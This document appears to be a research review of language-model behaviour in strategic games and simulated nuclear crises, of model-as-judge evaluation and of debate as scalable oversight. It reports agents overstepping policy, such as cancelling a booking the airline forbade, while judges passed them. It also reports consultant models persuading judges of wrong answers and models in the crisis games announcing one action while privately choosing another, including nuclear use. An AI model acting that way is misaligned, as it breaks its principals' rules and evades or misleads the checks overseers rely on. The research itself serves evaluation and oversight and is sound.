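A selfish player who knows which round is last has a reason to defect throughout, which would justify GPT-4's defections in ten-round games. But GPT-4 showed no sign of following this reasoning. Akata and colleagues found that its play did not change in the last round or when they varied the probability that the game would continue.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, removed the known ending. After every round their games stopped with probability p, which they told the players, or at the latest after 30 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its victim 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Ignoring the 30-round cap, a game lasts 1/p rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns 3/p and steady defection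 earns 5 + (1/p − 1). Cooperation is better when

3/p > 4 + 1/p, that is, when p < 1/2.

It therefore pays at two of the values they used, 10% and 25%, but not at the third, 75%.

They ran seven tournaments, most of which began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, they multiplied the number of copies of each player type by the square of its score divided by the average score, then rounded the result. Two copies of a type that scored 20% above average would become 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and adapted well to short games. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini cooperated much more, even when this lowered their scores, and in one tournament an OpenAI model died out. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most forgiving.

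Random endings make it harder for a model to recall the right answer, but the prompts still used the textbook payoffs and the letters C and D. The results do show that not all OpenAI models defect constantly the way GPT-4 did.

Some 2026 models do react to a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, with prompts built like Akata and colleagues'. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round games against a generous script, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if the prompt had described the opponent as cooperative, so the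 last-round defection Affonso found in Gemini models depends on the set-up.

### Which findings recur

GPT-4's quick retaliation has clearly recurred. Affonso measured how often a model cooperated immediately after its opponent had defected:

| Model | After a defection | After cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.3% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 92.8% |

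A score of 0% in the middle column doesn't establish a permanent grudge, because tit-for-tat would also score 0% there, yet it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. The right-hand column looks like tit-for-tat, although many of those rounds must come from games in which nobody had defected yet. GPT-4 was stricter, since it kept defecting after its opponent had cooperated eight times in a row. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated 91% of the time with a script that rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, but 18% of the time with a script designed to come out ahead of them.

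In Affonso's study, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls such patterns "strategic personalities" and attributes them mainly to the model's developer. But the models did not all face the same opponents. Nine frontier models played only against scripts, usually one game per condition, while the cheaper models also played each other. The four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time played only scripts, while the two that cooperated about 40% of the time also played other models, so some of that gap may come from the opponents.

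The patterns don't hold across versions either. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8% to 57%. How much a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't predict how much it demanded in negotiation games, where demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total.

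### Comparison with people

Affonso puts human cooperation at about 37% in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and at 10 to 20% in the last round of a repeated one, so the models' rates fall both above and below the human ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's unforgiving play with work by Fontana and colleagues, in which three models were at least as cooperative as a typical human player.

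A model's average can match people's even when its runs vary much less than people do. de Melo and colleagues compared 39 runs of each older model per condition with data from a similar number of people. They calculated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation the opponent's strategy accounted for after setting the other factors aside. The result was 0.96 for Claude 3.5, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for people. Because 39 runs of one model are much more alike than 39 people, treating the runs as a sample of a population would make the results look far more certain than they are.

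Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4. Some played ordinary GPT-4, and others played a version told to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, an instruction that had already helped against a ten-line script. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the second version and scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their scores did not differ reliably, though mutual cooperation rose slightly. People were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was human.

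### Simulated nuclear crises

Payoff tables leave out threats, bluffs and most of what makes real conflicts hard to interpret. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only their descriptions, without numbers. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

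| Games against other models | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 6 wins, 0 losses | 0 wins, 4 losses | 1 win, 3 losses |
| Deadline | 2 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

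GPT-5.2 looked passive in the games without a deadline, but all six of its wins came in the eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, that would happen only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2's opponents also mistook it for passive. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. The pattern also fits GPT-5.2's last-round defections in de Melo and colleagues' much simpler games. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stories themselves may account for some of the difference. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would show how much.

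## Having one model judge the answers of others

Researchers can use a script to add up the points in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not to decide which of two travel blog posts about Hawaii is better. They usually give that kind of comparison to a judge model. Many use formats that Zheng and colleagues described in a 2023 study, which also tested whether GPT-4's verdicts match people's.

### Three formats

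| Format | The judge reads | Verdict | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers | A, B or tie | A few models of similar quality |
| Single-answer grading | The question and one answer | A score from 1 to 10 | Many models, or a list that keeps growing |
| Reference-guided grading | The question, a reference solution and one or two answers | Either of the above | Questions with one right answer |

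The main drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of verdicts it requires. Six models form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. With 160 answers per model, that makes 2,400 comparisons, or 4,800 if the judge compares each pair in both orders. Grading the same answers one at a time takes 960 verdicts. Adding a seventh model requires another 1,920 verdicts for pairwise comparison in both orders, but only 160 for single grading.

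Pairwise comparison can detect differences between two answers that would both score 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected a change of judge to affect scores more than preferences. When scoring and pairwise comparison both produced a winner, GPT-4 chose the same one 97% of the time, but the two formats agreed on only 70% of comparisons when ties were included.

### What the prompt must contain

Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge to be impartial, explain its reasoning briefly and end with a verdict in a fixed format that a script can find. They label the answers A and B, so the judge doesn't see the models' names. For ordinary questions, they list six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge combines these into one verdict without any weights, so readers can't tell from a win which quality decided it. For mathematics, they list only correctness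 and helpfulness.

The judge also needs any material that the answer must be consistent with. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

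The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, measured this on a larger set with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so even the most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

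Giving a judge more text doesn't always help. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source, and placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Stating the requirements for the answer reduced false alarms the most.

A model judging a conversation needs to see the earlier turns. Zheng and colleagues first put each turn in its own prompt, and GPT-4 mixed up which model had said what. When a user asked for a plan based on "your second example", one model correctly planned an exhibit about a Dalí painting, its own second example. GPT-4 marked it down because the other model's second example was the *Mona Lisa*. The researchers then put both full conversations in one prompt and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

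### The MT-Bench study

MT-Bench, the question set from that study, contains 80 conversations, ten in each of eight categories. Each conversation has two questions, and the second builds on the first. In one, the model has to write the Hawaii post and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B answered all the questions.

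The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person judged at least 20 conversations, following instructions similar to GPT-4's and with a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions. Together they cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply.

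GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because a judge may favour an answer for its position. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question:

| Judges | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first question | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, first question | 81% | 63% |
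| GPT-4 and a person, second question | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, second question | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and a visitor, Chatbot Arena | 87% | 64% |

The well-known figure of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out more than a third of the data. On the first question, GPT-4's verdict was compared with a person's 1,343 times. Both named a winner in 859 of these comparisons, and they picked the same one in about 730. In the remaining 484 comparisons, at least one of them called a tie, and the published percentages imply that both did in only about a third of these. GPT-4 was therefore good at picking the winner when there was a clear one, but much worse at recognising when people saw no difference.

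Leaving out ties also makes judges that often contradict themselves look more reliable. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time without ties, close to GPT-4's 87%. With ties counted, GPT-3.5 fell to 54% and GPT-4 to 64%.

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, also doesn't show that it judges better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated how often the majority vote matches individual people, which is the most any judge could achieve on these votes. On the first question, this maximum was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 was 5 points short without ties and 15 points short with them.

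The choice of human standard can matter even more in specialist fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. In one study, the model judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

The 85% agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when the win rates were very different. MT-Bench includes many easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, so a team choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

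Some of the disagreement between people and GPT-4 may come from people's mistakes. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. But fluent explanations can persuade people of wrong verdicts, and the researchers didn't test any deliberately wrong explanations for comparison.

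### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who guess between A and B will agree half the time, and with a tie as a third option, a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement that researchers observe and pₑ is the agreement they would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench,

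without ties: κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

with ties: κ = (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.49

The same calculation gives 0.40 for the closely matched models with 70% agreement.

These figures assume that guessing judges choose every option equally often. The full version of kappa calculates pₑ from how often each judge uses each verdict, which can change the result a lot. If two judges each approve 90% of answers at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. An agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which had models check whether coding agents overstepped their limits, some judges had kappas near or below zero despite high agreement, because violations were so rare that a few disagreements about them greatly lowered kappa. A report should therefore include the number of each verdict along with agreement and kappa.

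Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 newer judges. The judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time when ties were left out, and their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 had 84.8% and 0.49, almost exactly GPT-4's figures from 2023. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement of about a third, but correcting for that alone would turn 85% into a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages leave out ties while their kappas seem to include them, which would explain most of the remaining gap.

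The new judges are much better than their MT-Bench scores suggest. JudgeBench, another set in the same study, labels answers by objective correctness instead of preference. On it, GPT-4o was right 66.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, though they were less than two points apart on MT-Bench. MT-Bench probably can't show the improvement because its human voters disagree with one another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by kappa and close to last on JudgeBench, so a judge that matches people's preferences may still be poor at spotting errors.

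### Why a judge accepts a wrong solution

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions that LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had answered. With each pair in both orders, this gave 20 verdicts. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct:

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with a solution that GPT-4 wrote separately | 3 of 20 |

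In one example, Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer was $115 and the other was $295. GPT-4 judged the second answer correct, then wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 and gave the sum as 295. When the researchers gave it the problem by itself, it got the correct total, $280.

When GPT-4 did the sum, its context already contained "295", which could have influenced the result. GPT-4 had also given its verdict before doing the arithmetic, and a total of 280 would have contradicted that verdict.

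Telling the judge to solve the problem first stops it from giving a verdict before working out an answer, but the candidate answers are still in its context. When two models disagreed on whether |x + 5| < 10 has 19 or 20 integer solutions, GPT-4 copied the wrong answer's working line by line and arrived at 20. It correctly found 19 when asked the question separately. Having GPT-4 write a reference answer in a separate run avoids this copying because the candidate answers aren't in that run's context, just as the guesser in Twenty Questions needs a context without the secret word.

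The test is small, and GPT-4's own reference can be wrong, which may lead the judge to reject correct answers. An answer key is safer where one exists. Claude Opus 4.6's score on JudgeBench suggests that the best recent judges are misled by wrong solutions much less often, although the benchmark doesn't test this particular cause.

References work less well when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that showing a judge the source article for a news summary raised its precision (the share of reported errors that were real), but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. A good summary can include different facts from the reference, and a judge may mark the difference as an error.

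Something similar happens when the answer is a plan for using software tools. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score such plans and compared their scores with a program's. Including a correct plan in the prompt brought some judges closer to the program's scores, but moved GPT-5.4 further away by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. The researchers found that these two judges penalised plans that did the same job as the correct one but in a different order.

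Verma and colleagues then gave Gemini a plan from an unrelated task as the reference. On medium and hard tasks, it did exactly as well as it had with the right plan. They call this anchoring, but a judge that followed the wrong plan should have done much worse. Having any reference at all may have made Gemini stricter.

### When the answer is a series of actions

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. The judge reads a transcript of the messages and tool calls, and may not be able to tell from it whether the agent did the right thing.

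In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. In one, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed it. A program that compared the final database with the correct one failed it.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that did not pass the database comparison. Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations by hand and weighted them to represent the full set. Against these labels, the judge was right 58.4% of the time about whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Passing every conversation would have been right 56.8% of the time, and the database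 comparison was right 81.8% of the time.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even with the company's policy in its prompt, so supplying the right material doesn't help if the judge can't apply it. Without the policy, the strongest judge passed six of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. A simple rule that flags any change in a task that calls for none also caught all 11, but only because Im had used the same criterion to select them.

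More specific questions can help a judge. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge checked phone-operating agents against a list of criteria and agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. But a judge that agrees with people on most criteria can still misjudge many whole tasks, because one wrong item can change the overall result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge matched people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 complete tasks, while a program that inspected the computer's files and settings matched them on 113 of the tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that misjudging 10 to 15% of runs can considerably change how agents are ranked.

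Reasoning first, which helped GPT-4 so much with mathematics, doesn't always help with tool use. Verma and colleagues turned the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, on and off and never saw a difference of more than 0.3 points. On hard tasks without a reference, all six judges came within about 77 to 82% of the program's scores for most of the models they assessed, whatever the judge's size. (This measures how close the scores were, not how many verdicts were right.)

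The original prompt had the judges start from full marks. Having them start from half marks raised the figure from 70.6% to 76.2% for the weakest model's plans, but by no more than one point for the three strongest models.

Researchers can test a transcript judge without human labels by damaging a good transcript and checking whether the judge prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this by swapping a tool's name, deleting a required argument or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist.

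### Judges that run their own checks

If the evidence isn't in the transcript, the judge can go and look for it. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, contrast an ordinary judge, which reads a fixed prompt and answers, with one that works in steps:

1. It chooses something to check, such as whether a file exists.
2. It runs the check with a tool, for example by opening the folder, running code or searching the web.
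3. It adds the result to its context.
4. It chooses another check or gives its verdict.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured the benefit on 516 agent runs that involved web research, files and databases, or office programs. For the last two kinds, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of the computer, then let the judge inspect it. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision P (here, the share of the judge's approvals that are right) with recall R (the share of successful runs it approves):

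F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Giving the judges tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The largest gains were on presentations, where the judge could open the finished slides. These scores are still modest, since a judge that approved every run would score 67 if half of them were successful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools, so a better model can sometimes make up for missing access. Allowing more rounds of checking also improved scores, but more reasoning didn't reliably do so.

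Tools are much less useful when everything the judge needs is already in the prompt. You et al. compared published and reproduced scores on fixed pairs of answers and found no consistent advantage for judges that run checks. On JudgeBench, the best judge that runs checks scored 66.7%, while the best ordinary judge in the comparison scored 67.7%. Both were small models and scored far below Claude Opus 4.6.

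Each check also takes time and money. A judge that opens web pages or files may encounter text written to manipulate it, and if it can change files, it can alter the evidence it is assessing. Running it on a disposable copy of the finished work, as Shi and colleagues did for the office tasks, at least protects the original.

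## Having two models argue before a judge

Debate is meant for cases where the judge has to rely on what others tell it, such as a question about a long document it hasn't read or a proof it can't follow. Two models argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A judge that can open the files or run the code can check an agent's work itself.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which researchers call scalable oversight. The two debaters each state an answer to a question and take turns making statements, then a human judge picks the winner. The three researchers meant it mainly as a training game. They hoped a model trained to win would learn to give answers it could defend, and could then answer questions without a debate.

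Most experiments since then have prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to do so. They measure how often the judge picks the correct answer, so they need questions with known answers.

### The protocol and its baselines

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Each question came with the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A debate ran as follows:

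1. The script gives both debaters the story and assigns each an answer to defend. The judge sees the question and both answers, but never the story.
2. Each debater makes private notes, then writes an argument of up to 150 words without seeing what the other is writing in that round.
3. A program compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations.
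4. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The debaters have a word limit because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. When they write simultaneously, neither gets the last word, though the evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge favoured whichever debater spoke second when they took turns, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between taking turns and writing simultaneously.

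Khan and colleagues compare debate with three other conditions. With no help, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. With the full text, it reads the story. In consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The researchers run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the wrong one, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's answer would be right half the time.

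### Debate about a hidden story

GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants in the main comparison. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Debate raised the model judge's accuracy from 48%, with no information about the story, to 76%. Accuracy with the full story was 92.5%, so debate closed about 63% of the gap. The human judges, 21 people selected from 30 recruits, were nearly as accurate as earlier readers who had the whole text. They did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript.

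Michael and colleagues had used the same kind of hidden text a year earlier. Debate helped their human judges when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues still found that weak arguments for the correct answer, usually with badly chosen quotations, were the most common cause of human error in debates. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

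The quotations seem to have helped the judge more than the arguments did. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges were less accurate with only the arguments than with both, and more accurate with only the quotations. Part of what the opposing debaters do is search the hidden story for the right passages. Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell considerably after that.

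### More persuasive debaters

Debaters that learn to win might fool the judge more often. To test this, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four models by changing how many drafts each wrote or having it revise its arguments after criticism. They rated the debaters by their wins against one another, which requires no answer key.

They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself and measured the judge's accuracy, which can vary in self-play even though the average win rate can't. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. As consultants improved, their skill at defending wrong answers grew faster than their skill at defending right ones.

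The researchers suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. This doesn't explain why debaters showed the reverse pattern. They probably did because they faced an opponent, and a better debater is also better at exposing flaws in the other side's case.

Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect when they extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judges' accuracy varied much.

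### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat answering without help, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article itself.

On text questions, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 judge slightly better and made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B judged worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were copies of itself.

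Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested a consultant that defends the answer it would choose itself, which was right 84% of the time on these questions. Judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer, though they also rejected more correct ones. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when the judge's main task is to catch a stronger model's errors.

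Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not assign sides. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. A critic, a second instance of the same model, decided whether to agree. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition had no critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, and the percentages show how many problems each model solved by itself.

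| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judging prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

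The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. The first two pairs in the table have almost the same gap, but only one improved. Elasky and colleagues found two better predictors. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

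With only five pairs, this pattern is plausible but not established. It suggests a quick test to run before any debates, comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on problems with known answers. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single criticism was as useful as a full debate.

On expert-level questions, a debate may leave a weak judge no better than guessing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report 49.2% accuracy for judges who read a standard debate between two models that had given different answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% when the models could instead look for the exact point on which they disagreed and change their minds. If a share T of discussions ends with both models on the correct answer, a share D ends in disagreement, and the judge picks correctly in a share q of those disagreements, then

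accuracy ≈ T + D × q.

In a standard debate nobody can concede, so T = 0, D = 1 and accuracy equals q, which is about one half for a judge who can't follow the arguments. Letting the models agree raises T without making the judge more capable. If both models settle on a wrong answer, the judge will almost always accept it, so the method depends on their honesty. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth.

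### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may also come to a debate with firm views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Copies of GPT-4o argued using scientific sources, and the participants gave an answer before and after each session.

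| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

The researchers report a 15.2-point advantage for debate among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptical ones, but these figures compare only the final answers. Subtracting each group's starting accuracy gives advantages of 14.4 and 2.0 points. Much of the difference came from consultants who argued mainstream judges out of correct answers. These judges abandoned correct answers in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debates.

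Model judges scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% when their prompts gave them the background and beliefs of particular people.

The largest recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture of model judges. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated two specific statements, one true and one false, in three turns of at most 100 words. Model judges read the same debates, and the results below are for models given no instructions about what to believe.

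| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically reliable. People who talked to a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

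The title contrasts people with models, and people did improve most, but they still finished far below every commercial model. They also started below the 50% that guessing would give, so a debate that only made them doubt their first answers could have raised their accuracy to 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The study shows that the debate improved people's answers, but not that they could reliably tell which side was right.

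Combining the judgements of several people helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not reliably help the models.

### What could reconcile the results

Debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues point out that a model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not have known the answer in advance, while most of the facts in their own study were probably in the models' training data.

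What a judge already knows matters because a debate can spoil correct answers as well as repair wrong ones. Let a be the judge's accuracy beforehand, r the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects and s the share of its correct answers that the debate spoils. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s.

For Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, a was 64.2%, and their figures imply that r was about 43% and s about 13%. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any judge who started above roughly 76%, and one who started at 90% would fall to about 82%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a knowledgeable judge should be harder to mislead. Even so, a threshold like this could explain why the same kind of debate helps people and harms a well-informed model. It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 started at 84.8% and still improved.

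A judge seems to gain little from a debate if it is as capable as the debaters, because it has little to learn from them, or if it is very weak, because it can't make use of what they write. In Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the capable judge and Gemma 7B the weak one. In the 2026 study, the capable judge was perhaps Claude Sonnet 4, and the weak one was Gemma 3 4B. Human judges fit this pattern less well, since they gained from debate even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the widest of all. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may have had less practice at judging debates than at answering questions directly, which would also put model judges at a disadvantage.

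What a judge can verify depends on the task. In the code experiments, a critic could name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could work through that one case. On a question about obscure physics, the judge may have no way to test either side's claims.

No study has varied all of these factors separately, and choosing between them is difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on the safety of advanced AI, observes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while a weaker model may reason too poorly to give a useful verdict. Jiang and colleagues object that hiding a document is a poor way to simulate a lack of expertise, because even a judge who knows the subject can fall for a sophisticated falsehood. Results from hidden-text debates therefore apply best to cases where the judge lacks evidence that the debaters can quote.

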